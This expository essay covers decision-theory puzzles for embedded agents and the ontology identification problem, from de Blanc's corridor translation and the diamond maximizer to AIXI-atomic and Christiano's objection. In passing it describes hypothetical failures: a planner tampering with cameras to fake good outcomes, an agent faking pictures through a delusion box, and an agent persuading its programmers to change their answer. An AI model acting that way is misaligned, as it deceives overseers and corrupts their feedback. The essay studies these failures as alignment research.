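In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein traces the failure to the comparison between actions. An agent that only wants at least \$7 doesn't need to compare them. It takes an action once it has proved that taking it yields at least \$7, so the proof's premise, that the agent takes the action, is true. It can prove this for the \$10 but not for the \$5. But somebody has to choose the threshold. With a threshold of \$4 the agent may settle for \$5, and with \$11 it finds no acceptable action. If the agent instead has a default action and switches only when it can prove that another action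 is better, it is comparing actions again and the problem returns.

Another repair, in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), adds a first step that Nesov had suggested: if the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. Suppose the agent could prove both that taking \$10 yields 10 and that it yields 0. Together these imply that it won't take \$10, so it would take \$10, and the proof system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system can therefore prove at most one outcome for each action. But the agent has to know whether a proof exists at all, which requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The agent also gets stuck if some action has no provable outcome.

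Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that considers outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the one being considered. This is safe for an agent choosing its own action, but not for judging another program. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", in a world where "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "Medium". This vacuously implies that outputting "Medium" would yield 3, so the procedure may recommend "Medium". A designer therefore couldn't rely on it to find out what a simpler machine should have done.

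Outside proof systems, the analogous repair is for the agent to take every action occasionally at random and learn from experience what each leads to, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains. But these random trials can mislead the agent. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft, so the trials suggest that stealing is worthwhile, even though an agent that stole as a matter of policy would never get the job.

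The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why an agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood at all, when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes \$10. That is an ordinary possibility, because such agents could exist. This avoids the contradiction but requires a way to put a different agent in the same position. Demski and Garrabrant note that cutting an agent-shaped hole in the universe is most of the work, and in `world2()` the hole has to include the predictor.

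### Right preferences, wrong account of control

All of these agents have the right preferences. They want more money, and the world program counts it correctly. The definition of a faithful translation assumed that the agent's mathematical intuition subroutine makes no mistakes. But the subroutine can mislead the agent even when the statements it assigns high probability are all true. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The subroutine assigns probability close to 1 to the statements that action 1 returns 1 and that action 2 returns 5. The agent therefore chooses action 2 and gets 5. Both implications are true, the first because its premise is false, so a test that scored the subroutine on the truth of such statements would not detect the error.

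Agents can also overestimate how much their choices control. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a trading agent that faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal costing it \$150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there will be a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a message asking for \$100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An agent that treats its choice as evidence pays when it gets the message, because paying would mean there is no scandal. But its willingness to pay affects only whether the researcher asks, not whether there is a scandal. It loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = \$100.2 million on average, while an agent that refuses loses 0.004 × 150 = \$0.6 million.

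Philosophers still disagree about which correlations amount to control. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends causal decision theory, which recommends taking both boxes. It starts from a case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so that giving up smoking would not prevent the cancer. It then moves in stages to Newcomb's problem and asks where an opponent would start to disagree. For a designer, whether the correlation amounts to control depends partly on how the predictor works. If the predictor runs something equivalent to the agent's computation, the agent's output determines the prediction. If it examines a lesion, the world program should set `box2` from the lesion, and no proof will connect the value of `box2` to what `agent()` returns.

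### Hardware that runs S imperfectly

$S$ is a mathematical object, but the chip that runs it can make mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein hold that an agent should ask what would follow if its algorithm, rather than its hardware, had a different output. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor correctly predicts what $S$ returns, but the chip does the opposite with probability $e$. The expected payoff is $1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000e$ if $S$ returns 1 and $1{,}000(1-e)$ if $S$ returns 2. Returning 1 is better for every value of $e$, so faults do little harm here if the world program describes them correctly.

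Hardware faults do more harm if the agent learns from what its hardware does. When a fault makes an agent that normally takes both boxes take only the second, it finds that box empty, because the predictor expected it to take both. When a fault makes an agent that normally takes one box take both, it gets \$1,001,000. Either way, the faults make taking both boxes look better. The agent would learn the right lesson only if the predictor's copy failed at the same moments as the chip. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev rejects a similar proposal, to assume that agents occasionally act at random, because separate copies would realistically not fail together.

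Physical computers also affect the world in ways that don't depend on their output. Slepnev's method is meant only for worlds that depend on what `agent()` returns. If world programs can inspect the agent's code or count its processor cycles, no agent can do well in every world. Real computers use power and give off heat at every step, and Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat because some of its options take more computation than others. Similarly, a heating controller that does enough computation to decide whether to warm a small room will warm it whatever it decides. Supposing a different output for $S$ doesn't account for this heat, because two programs can return the same answer after very different amounts of computation.

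## A corridor with one cell too many: translating a goal between two small models

The agents in Newcomb's problem never replace their world program. When a learning agent replaces its model, its goal may no longer refer to anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. Demski and Garrabrant connect such crises with a routine need of embedded agents, which must work mostly with rough models that contain things like tables and chairs, and must decide when to switch to a more accurate one.

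De Blanc proposes that the designers write the utility function once, for a model they understand, and let an algorithm translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. They could do this before switching the agent on. Dai's proposal could use such an algorithm, because its utility function must cover a long list of world programs that nobody could examine one by one. De Blanc worked out a very small case with one old model and one new one.

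### States, actions and readings

The method applies to what de Blanc calls finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, in which each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. An output matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of the readings in each state. The old model, $O_0$, and the new one, $O_1$, have the same actions and readings but can have different states. Actions come from outside the model, as in AIXI, so the method doesn't help find the agent inside a world program.

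A map $\phi$ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If $U(t)$ is the utility of old state $t$, the translated utility of new state $s$ is the average

$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_t \phi_{ts}\, U(t).$$

De Blanc wants the structure of the two models to determine $\phi$, so the names of the states must not matter. If the models are identical apart from the names, $\phi$ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, $\phi$ should come close to such a pairing. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

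### Scoring a map

To score $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, one can translate the new state into old states with $\phi$, apply $T_0^x$, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The product $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should therefore be close to $T_1^x$. The sensor readings should agree too, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$. The same requirements apply in the other direction.

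De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, this is $\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$. It is zero when the two are equal and infinite when $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. Writing $D$ for the sum of the divergences over all columns of a matrix, the best maps minimise

$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

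(De Blanc's printed formula has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in the last two terms, which multiply matrices of incompatible sizes. The version above follows the paper's explanation in words.)

In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader asked why de Blanc chose this measure, which changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. He always treats a model's own matrix as the truth and the translated one as the approximation. A map therefore gets an infinite penalty for ruling out something that can happen, but only a finite one for allowing something that can't.

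### Four cells against five

An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. In the old model's matrix for moving right, $T_0^R$, every column contains a single 1, which is in row 2 for the first cell, row 3 for the second, and row 4 for the third and fourth. The sensor matrix $A_0$ has identical columns for the two middle cells because the agent can't tell them apart by looking.

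The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and makes small changes as long as they improve the score. The best of 10 runs gave the following $\phi$, written here with one row for each new cell:

| New cell | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
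| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells correspond to the old end cells, the second and fourth cells to the old second and third, and the new middle cell is split almost evenly between the two old middle cells. (Its row adds up to 0.999 because of rounding.) The sensor largely determines the mapping at the ends. If $\phi$ moved some of the fifth cell's weight to a middle cell, the old model would no longer predict the reading "right end" with certainty, and the score would worsen.

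The fit is poor in the middle. In the new model, an agent that moves right from the third cell always reaches the fourth. The old model, used through the two maps, gives that outcome a probability of only 0.36, with about 0.50 for reaching the fifth cell and 0.14 for staying in the third. This one column adds $-\ln 0.36$, or about 1.02, to the score. No choice of maps can bring the total to zero, because $T_1^L$, the new matrix for moving left, has rank 4, while any product that passes through $T_0^L$ has rank at most 3.

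De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is roughly true for the old cells, which return to themselves with probability at least 0.85. But the new third cell returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and is more likely to end up as either of its neighbours.

### What happens to the goals

De Blanc's agent wants to stand at the right end, so $U = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. The translated utility is $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the agent walks to the new right end, as most people would expect.

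If the agent wants to stand in the second cell instead, the translated utility is $(0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0)$. The agent still prefers the second cell, but if it is in the third and moving one step lowers its utility by more than 0.497, it will stay there. No observation could show which old cell the new third cell "really" is, even though 0.503 looks like a probability.

The averaging can also change an agent's attitude to risk. Suppose utility is the number of steps from the left wall, so $U = (0, 1, 2, 3)$. The translated values are about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. In the old corridor, the agent was indifferent between the second cell and a coin toss between the first and third. In the new one, it prefers the second cell for certain, since the toss is worth only 0.75. Near the right wall it does the opposite, preferring a coin toss between the third and fifth cells to the fourth for certain.

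The translation is not faithful for some goals. Suppose the designers want the agent as far as possible from both walls. In the old corridor the two middle cells are equally good, so $U = (0, 1, 1, 0)$. In the new one only the third cell is best, but the translation gives the second, third and fourth cells the same value, apart from rounding, so the agent may stop one step from a wall. To rank the third cell highest, a map would have to match its neighbours partly to the old end cells, which the sensor readings contradict. Whatever the map, $U \circ \phi$ also cannot give a new state more utility than the best old one, even if the new state is better, because an average of old utilities cannot exceed the highest of them.

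Even the goal of standing at the right end may not translate to the right end of the new corridor. De Blanc mentions that, with some stretching, one might want the agent to stop a step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than expected. This would be correct if the designers chose the goal because there was a power socket three steps from the left wall. In the old model, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left" are the same cell, so both goals are written $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. The method therefore gives them the same translation, which must be wrong for one of them because they are different cells in the longer corridor.

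### Two states that differ only in value

Two models can match perfectly and still not determine how to translate the goal. Suppose a valve sends hot water either to a child's bedroom or to a storeroom. The controller can leave the valve alone or switch it, and its only sensor shows that the boiler is running. The old model has the states "bedroom" and "storeroom", with utilities 1 and 0. The new model, taken from a plan of the pipes, has the states "up" and "down". In both models, leaving the valve alone keeps the state the same, switching it exchanges the two states, and the sensor reading never changes.

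One map pairs "up" with "bedroom", and another pairs it with "storeroom". Both have a perfect score of zero, so which one hill climbing finds depends on the starting numbers. Suppose "up" is the bedroom and the controller knows the valve starts there. It leaves the valve alone if it has the first map, but if it has the second, it immediately diverts the heat to the storeroom, and its sensor never shows that anything is wrong.

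A cautious designer might prefer a map that gives each pairing a probability of one half. The controller would then be indifferent between the positions, which at least reflects its ignorance. But this map scores $8 \ln 2$, or about 5.5, so the criterion favours either definite answer over this even split.

The same thing happens whenever the new model has a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a rearrangement of the new states that leaves all transition and output matrices unchanged. Then $\phi\sigma$, paired with $\sigma^{-1}\phi^{-1}$, scores exactly as well as the original pair of maps. The models' structure can therefore determine the translated utility only if $\sigma$ leaves that utility unchanged too. A parent's preference for a warm bedroom over a warm storeroom fails this condition when $\sigma$ swaps the two rooms.

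Human feedback can leave a similar gap. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a robot hand and a button in a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the reward for pressing the button goes up by 1 in one state and down by 1 in its mirror image, an evaluator who considers both states equally likely would give the same feedback as before, so feedback can't rule out the altered reward. The ambiguity disappears if the designers know beforehand that the evaluator doesn't care about the orientation of the scene, but that kind of assumption would be false for the valve.

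The same problem has come up in imitation learning with larger systems. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) train a robot to imitate an expert with a different body by matching distances between the robot's situations to distances between the expert's. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the robot learns a policy that is optimal up to an isometry, a transformation that preserves distances. Reversing a corridor preserves its distances, so distances alone can't distinguish its right end from its left. De Blanc's method can tell them apart because both of his models have the same commands "left" and "right".

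Fickinger and colleagues get an optimal policy by running their method several times from different random starts. Somebody who knows the task can pick out the right run, but an agent translating its only statement of the goal has nothing to check the results against. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an alternative for cases where some pairs of matching states are already known, and one such pair would be enough for the valve.

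### Larger models and learned maps

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. Even for the corridor, hill climbing found several local optima, which are maps that no small change could improve even though better ones existed. He leaves open how to handle new sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models. A reader in the forum discussion thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. The valve example supports part of this objection, because it has two perfect maps and a faster search would only find one of them sooner.

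Robotics researchers have since built much larger systems on similar principles, mainly to reuse skills instead of goals. *Cross Domain Policy Transfer with Effect Cycle-Consistency* (2024) describes how to train maps between two models so that translating the next state gives the same result as predicting it in the other model, which is close to de Blanc's requirement. These maps also translate actions, so the two robots can have different motors. But errors in the maps and the predictive model add up when a system applies them repeatedly.

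*Learning to Undo* (Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns a map from new observations back to old ones. The algorithm runs the same random sequences of actions in both settings and adjusts the map until the means and higher moments of the translated observations match those of the old observations at every time step. It then applies the old policy to the translated observations, much as de Blanc applies the old utility function to translated states. This often came close to the best possible performance on simulated control tasks and Atari games, with a tenth of the data needed to learn from scratch. In some of these tests, the old policy used sensor readings and the new setting supplied only images.

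The algorithm could solve the valve problem if the valve always started at the bedroom in both settings, because the wrong map would give the wrong statistics at the first step. If the two starting positions were equally likely, both maps would match the statistics perfectly. Mahajan and colleagues also assume that the two settings are the same task seen through different sensors, and that some map recovers the old observations exactly. No such map exists for the four-cell corridor, because it was a mistake about the world. An agent whose physics turns out to be wrong would have the same problem.

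De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. In *ontological crisis in humans*, Dai doubts that people translate their values at all. As far as he can tell, they keep their old ontology and its utility function, and add rules for consulting the new physics in a few special circumstances. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still puts cups on it. An AI that worked this way would predict with its five-cell model and evaluate with its four-cell model, and it would still need something like $\phi$ to translate the predictions into four-cell terms.

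## An agent told to make diamonds: goals stated in a physics that turns out wrong

De Blanc's method needs two models small enough to write out as matrices. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, instead set a problem about the whole physical universe. He asked for a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible. The program can use any finite amount of computation, so it doesn't have to be practical, but Yudkowsky still considered the problem extremely hard.

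### Why diamond

The goal of making diamonds has a short definition, so it can test whether human values are hard to give a machine only because they are so complicated. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (joined by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, with time measured along each atom's own path, as in relativity. A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ carbon atoms, so keeping it for a year adds about $10^{22}$ atom-years.

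An early version of the definition required three neighbours instead of four, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, pointed out the mistake. Carbon atoms in graphite have three neighbours, so the agent would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond. The corrected definition still counts one atom in every molecule of neopentane, a gas whose molecules have a central carbon atom bonded to four others. An agent maximizing the total would still make diamond, because almost every atom in a large diamond counts, compared with one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms.

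Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* simplifies the task further. (Arbital was a website Yudkowsky started to explain such questions.) The agent runs on a processor outside the physical universe, as AIXI does, so the designers don't have to find it inside a world program. It also meets no other agents like itself. The designers already know exactly what they want, and only have to choose the possible universes and find the diamonds in each.

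### What the programmers may not know

The programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. Arbital calls this an unknown substrate.

Alternatively, the programmers may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model, which Arbital calls an unknown representation. Suppose the model stores each atom as a number for its type, with 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A short function can count the entries of type 6 that have exactly four neighbours of type 6. Suppose the agent then saves memory by replacing the $10^{22}$ entries for a diamond with one entry that records a crystal pattern and its size. The function now returns zero, although the agent's physics and predictions have not changed.

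According to Arbital, changes of this second kind are likely to cause trouble first, because a learning agent will probably find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

### Programs with no place to read off diamonds

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions and predict its inputs. If the inputs come from a webcam, the designers know that a program's output is a prediction of the webcam's bits, but they don't know how the program produces it. The program may well contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model. AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI restricted to programs under $l$ bits long that run in less than $t$ steps, has the same problem.

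Rewarding pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because the agent could fake the pictures, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

It is easy enough to change AIXI's formula. A program $q$ and a series of actions $a_{1:m}$ together determine everything that happens, so the utility function $u$ can take these as its arguments instead of the rewards:

$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m}\; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m})\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

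An agent that follows this formula has no reason to delude itself, because a picture of a diamond is worth nothing unless $u$ finds a diamond in the run. But somebody has to write $u$ so that it works for every program, which could be very hard. In an example from Arbital, a program predicts the webcam well by simulating another universe, in which an advanced civilisation works out what the webcam will show. To count the diamonds in our world, $u$ would have to find that civilisation in the run and decode its reasoning, and this would work only if the civilisation had kept a count.

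A utility function on the agent's history of actions and inputs can be defined without examining the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses. But some of these programs stop making predictions after a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can identify all of them. The designer therefore has to decide what it means for the predictions to stop. Wyeth and Hutter contrast two interpretations, one in which the agent has died and one in which the hypothesis doesn't specify what comes next.

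The choice can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent asks for a reward of 1 or 2 at each step, and the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Whenever the agent asks for 2, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before it gets the reward. Always asking for 1 is worth 1. If the end means death, always asking for 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent should ask for 1. If the end means ignorance, their rule is to assume the worst possible continuation, which here is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, including the one where the interaction ended. Always asking for 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should ask for 2.

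Neither interpretation is right for diamonds. A diamond factory can keep running after the agent has been destroyed, and a good diamond maximiser would sacrifice itself for a large enough factory. A utility function on the agent's inputs couldn't represent this preference, because the inputs stop when the agent is destroyed.

### A universe of classical atoms

AIXI-atomic, the next agent in Arbital's article, considers only programs that simulate universes of classical atoms, as a physicist in 1900 might have described them. These programs all store atoms in the same format, so a single function can count the diamonds in any of them. The article assumes that the simulated physics reproduces everything the programmers have observed so far, even if some of the rules look arbitrary. It also assumes that the agent knows how simulated light falling on its webcam turns into data. The agent otherwise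 works like AIXI, but it maximises expected diamond instead of reward.

Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and would go on making diamonds. Getting an agent to do the same is what Arbital calls the utility rebinding problem, and it reported that no candidate formula was known. AIXI-atomic can't even represent the idea that atoms have parts, because none of its programs contains protons.

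But classical atoms can form a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. Suppose the quantum laws take 5,000 bits to write down, and the classical laws and the computer take another 1,000. A program that ran the quantum laws directly would have $2^{1000}$ times the weight of the atomic computer, but AIXI-atomic can't consider such a program. Its main alternative to the atomic computer is to keep ordinary atoms and record every surprising measurement as an exception. If each exception takes one bit, the atomic computer becomes the better explanation after at most 6,000 exceptions.

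AIXI-atomic therefore comes to believe that it lives in a classical universe, where a giant computer made of atoms simulates our world and sends the results to the agent's webcam. It tries to maximise the amount of diamond in that outer universe. A diamond in a jeweller's shop doesn't count, because on this hypothesis it is only a pattern in the computer's memory. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do. Its behaviour could be very strange, but its predictions would be about as good as a physicist's, so the designers couldn't detect the problem by testing them.

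Designers today could use quantum physics instead, which would avoid this particular mistake. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them.

### Disbelief and indifference

The obvious repair is to let the agent consider quantum universes as well. Suppose the designers do this but keep the function that counts classical carbon atoms. It finds none in a universe made of quarks, so it gives every such universe the same utility, $c$. Let $p$ be the probability of quark universes, and let $D(\pi)$ be the expected amount of diamond in the atomic universes if the agent follows policy $\pi$. Then

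$$EU(\pi) = (1-p)\,D(\pi) + p\,c.$$

The agent's policy can't change what its universe is made of, so neither $p$ nor $c$ depends on $\pi$. As long as $p$ is less than 1, the best policy is the one with the highest $D(\pi)$, which is the policy AIXI-atomic would choose.

For example, suppose the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure, correctly, that the world is made of quarks. One plan would produce ten tonnes of diamond if the world is classical and none if it is made of quarks. Another would produce nine tonnes in the classical case and a billion in the quark case. The agent chooses the first plan, because all its decisions depend on the one-in-a-million chance that the world is classical.

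Dai's weights on world programs could likewise represent either how likely the agent thinks each world is or how much it cares about that world. The designers of a diamond maximiser therefore need more than accurate beliefs in the agent. They also need a utility function that identifies diamonds in whatever universe the agent comes to believe in.

### Models that designers can read

Arbital's first suggestion is to restrict the agent to hypotheses that the designers can interpret, such as models made of causes and effects. Hibbard had already built a small example. His agent learns a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a list of variables with a rule for how each one's next value depends on the current values. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, it selects the most probable network $q$ and computes

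$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the network's hidden variables. If such an agent wanted diamonds and was 90 per cent sure that a stone was diamond and not glass, it would value the stone at 0.9 of a diamond.

Hibbard's agent has to find "the environment variable that is not observed". In his test world, the two observed variables repeat a seven-step sequence, apart from occasional random failures. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations of values, too few to track seven steps, so the model needs a third variable. Hibbard wrote a program to test all 1,458 candidates for the shortest possible model. Only one set of rules fits, and it has exactly one hidden variable, so the description refers to the right variable.

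Readable models are harder to rely on in a larger world. AIXI-atomic also uses them, and it goes wrong because the atoms in its models can form a computer that simulates something else. Any modelling language that can explain all computable data can describe such a computer, so the diamonds may still be hidden in a simulation inside a readable model. The hope described on Arbital is for a richer language of objects, causes and categories, in which the simplest accurate model would already include a category for diamond, perhaps as number 803,844. The designers wouldn't need to know the number in advance, but they would need some way to find the category.

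### Finding diamond by its structure or its effects

The designers could look for diamond in the AI's model by its structure. Arbital sketches a search for things made of six X near six Y and six Z, each joined by shared X to four similar things in a tetrahedron. For carbon, X, Y and Z would be electrons, protons and neutrons. The designers could repeat the search whenever the model changed, but they would have to understand the modelling language well enough to guess how carbon would appear in it.

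Small errors in the description would also matter. The description specifies six neutrons, but about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven. An atom counts only if it and all four of its neighbours fit the description, so the search would count about $0.989^5$, or 95 per cent, of the atoms inside a natural diamond. An agent maximising the count would then have a reason to break up existing diamonds and remove the carbon-13.

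A description may also match nothing. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of an agent told to find the sister of someone who has no sister. Hibbard suggests that an agent in this position could keep learning in case it finds a match.

Another approach is to give the agent labelled photographs and define diamond as whatever causes the ones labelled "diamond". Hibbard's second test world shows how a model can distinguish a sensor reading from its cause. The agent can overwrite its only sensor, which normally shows a variable that changes only every few steps. If the agent overwrites the reading for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value, so something other than the sensor must have stored that value. Hibbard rewards the agent for correctly predicting the stored value. It is right 87.5 per cent of the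 time if it leaves the sensor alone and 50 per cent if it keeps overwriting it.

However, a photograph of a diamond has many causes. Light entered the camera, a stone reflected the light, pressure deep underground formed the stone, and a photographer decided to take the picture. The designers would need enough varied examples to single out the stone and to rule out glass that looks the same in photographs. Distant agents might also manipulate the inference by simulating the AI's experiences.

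### Several levels, and questions for the programmers

A realistic agent would model the world at several levels of detail, thinking about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. If its goal referred to diamond at a level above atoms, the agent could learn that atoms have nuclei without changing the goal, much as Dai thinks people keep their ordinary concepts when they learn physics. The agent would still need a rule to connect the levels when its model of atoms changes.

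Arbital reported no known way to do probability theory with such models, even with unlimited computing power. It suggests starting with a two-level model, perhaps of a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. The lower level should be only partly filled in, because an agent that had to work out every detail would gain nothing from the higher level.

When several things in the model could be diamond, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. Arbital recommends this over averaging the possibilities, which is roughly how de Blanc's translation handles the middle cell in the corridor example. An agent that gives equal weight to diamond and graphite might make whichever is easier to make, even though its programmers could have told it they never wanted graphite.

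But the agent also has to identify the programmers. If its goal defines them as things made of carbon atoms, it may stop recognizing them at the same moment it stops recognizing diamonds. The agent must also have no reason to influence the programmers' answer, since it could otherwise persuade them to say that graphite counts as diamond. Arbital suggests that the agent should treat what the goal refers to as a historical fact, which its later actions can't change.

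The programmers might be able to inspect each change to a system's model and correct the goal by hand. According to Arbital, this is most feasible for a system that runs on fixed, known algorithms and doesn't rewrite itself. For such a system, the programmers might never need a general solution.

### Is carbon-14 carbon?

Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has eight neutrons instead of six. A designer working in 1900 couldn't have said whether it should count, because nobody knew about neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons. Someone who values diamonds because they last might reasonably exclude it, since it decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. The agent could know every physical fact about carbon-14 without knowing whether its designers would want it.

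Arbital compares this to asking whether chimpanzees are people, meaning whether we should care about them as we care about people. Someone who has only encountered humans and rocks can use the word "person" without trouble. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of these, such as planning and empathy, but have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will either include chimpanzees or exclude them, so an algorithm that automatically rewrites the definition makes a moral decision.

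*Implications of automated ontology identification* discusses where the information for such decisions would come from. If identifying the right concept requires an understanding of our values, it is puzzling how an algorithm could do this from a small, narrow set of examples. One answer in the discussion is that people often grasp each other's concepts from very few examples, and can tell when someone has understood. But people have similar brains and experiences, and an AI might not fill in the gaps between examples as a person would.

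Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the value judgements. Researchers could first ask how an agent should redefine carbon if there were only one kind of carbon nucleus, and then look for ways to detect borderline cases and refer them to people.

Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems of unequal difficulty. In the easiest cases, a bridge law connects the old concept to the new one. For example, a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons. Pain is harder because it can correspond to different physical states in humans and chimpanzees, or in the same brain at different times. In the hardest cases, a new theory changes what the concepts mean, as Einstein's physics did with Newton's concept of mass.

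Diamond is one of the easier cases by this classification, at least once somebody knows the bridge law. This supports Yudkowsky's use of diamond to show how little we know, because designers who can't specify a goal about diamonds probably can't specify one about people either. But a method that worked for diamonds might fail for people.

### Christiano's objection

In a comment on *Diamond maximizer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the problem was much easier than the one people really care about. He also objected to the longer Arbital article because he thought the difficulty came from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define, he argued, that designers are tempted to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is in that model. He thought everyone agreed that this was a dead end for real goals, and it seemed to him almost as clearly a dead end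 for diamonds.

The proposals Christiano took seriously specify the goal indirectly, defining the AI's behaviour in terms of its perceptions without referring to atoms or any other particular ontology. Suppose an AI is meant to do what its programmers want, and learns from experience what a programmer is. If it later discovers that people are made of quantum fields, it can use the same learning method to find the programmers again. Christiano thought it more likely that its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust automatically along with its beliefs about physics. Six months and several discussions later, he still considered the objection serious and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded in the same way.

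The closest thing to a reply in the Arbital article is its discussion of how an agent would find its programmers. Christiano's approach avoids a definition in terms of carbon atoms. But if the designers define the programmers by the data from one camera, anything that controls the camera can impersonate them. If the definition is general enough to work with a new camera, the agent again has to find the programmers in its model of the world. Learning doesn't obviously settle which definition the agent ends up with, because "the person at the keyboard" and "whatever sends these keystrokes" fit the same data as long as nobody tampers with the keyboard.

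Christiano's objection is convincing against the story about new physics, because an agent that learned about people through its senses would have little reason to lose track of them just because it discovered quarks. The objection is less convincing against the problem of unknown representation. Christiano agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world was a real problem, but he found diamonds a strange way to approach it. He said that everyone he had talked to at MIRI fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, and that he knew of no public writing that spelled it out.

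He later worked on a closely related problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening. The predictor may have information about the tampering that never appears in the predicted pictures. The designers know what cameras and people are, but they don't know how to find that information inside the predictor.

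## Finding the same concept in two different models

Yudkowsky could define diamond in one sentence, but nobody knew how to find the concept in an AI's model. Most of what people value has no definition at all. In *The Pointers Problem*, from 2020, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth points out that people infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from light and sound, rather than perceiving them directly. These things are hidden variables in a person's model of the world, and Wentworth argues that human values are functions of such variables. An AI with a better model may have no variables that match them.

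Suppose somebody wants ghosts to be happy. This wish is about the ghosts, so believing that they are happy wouldn't be enough to satisfy it. But if there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do to help.

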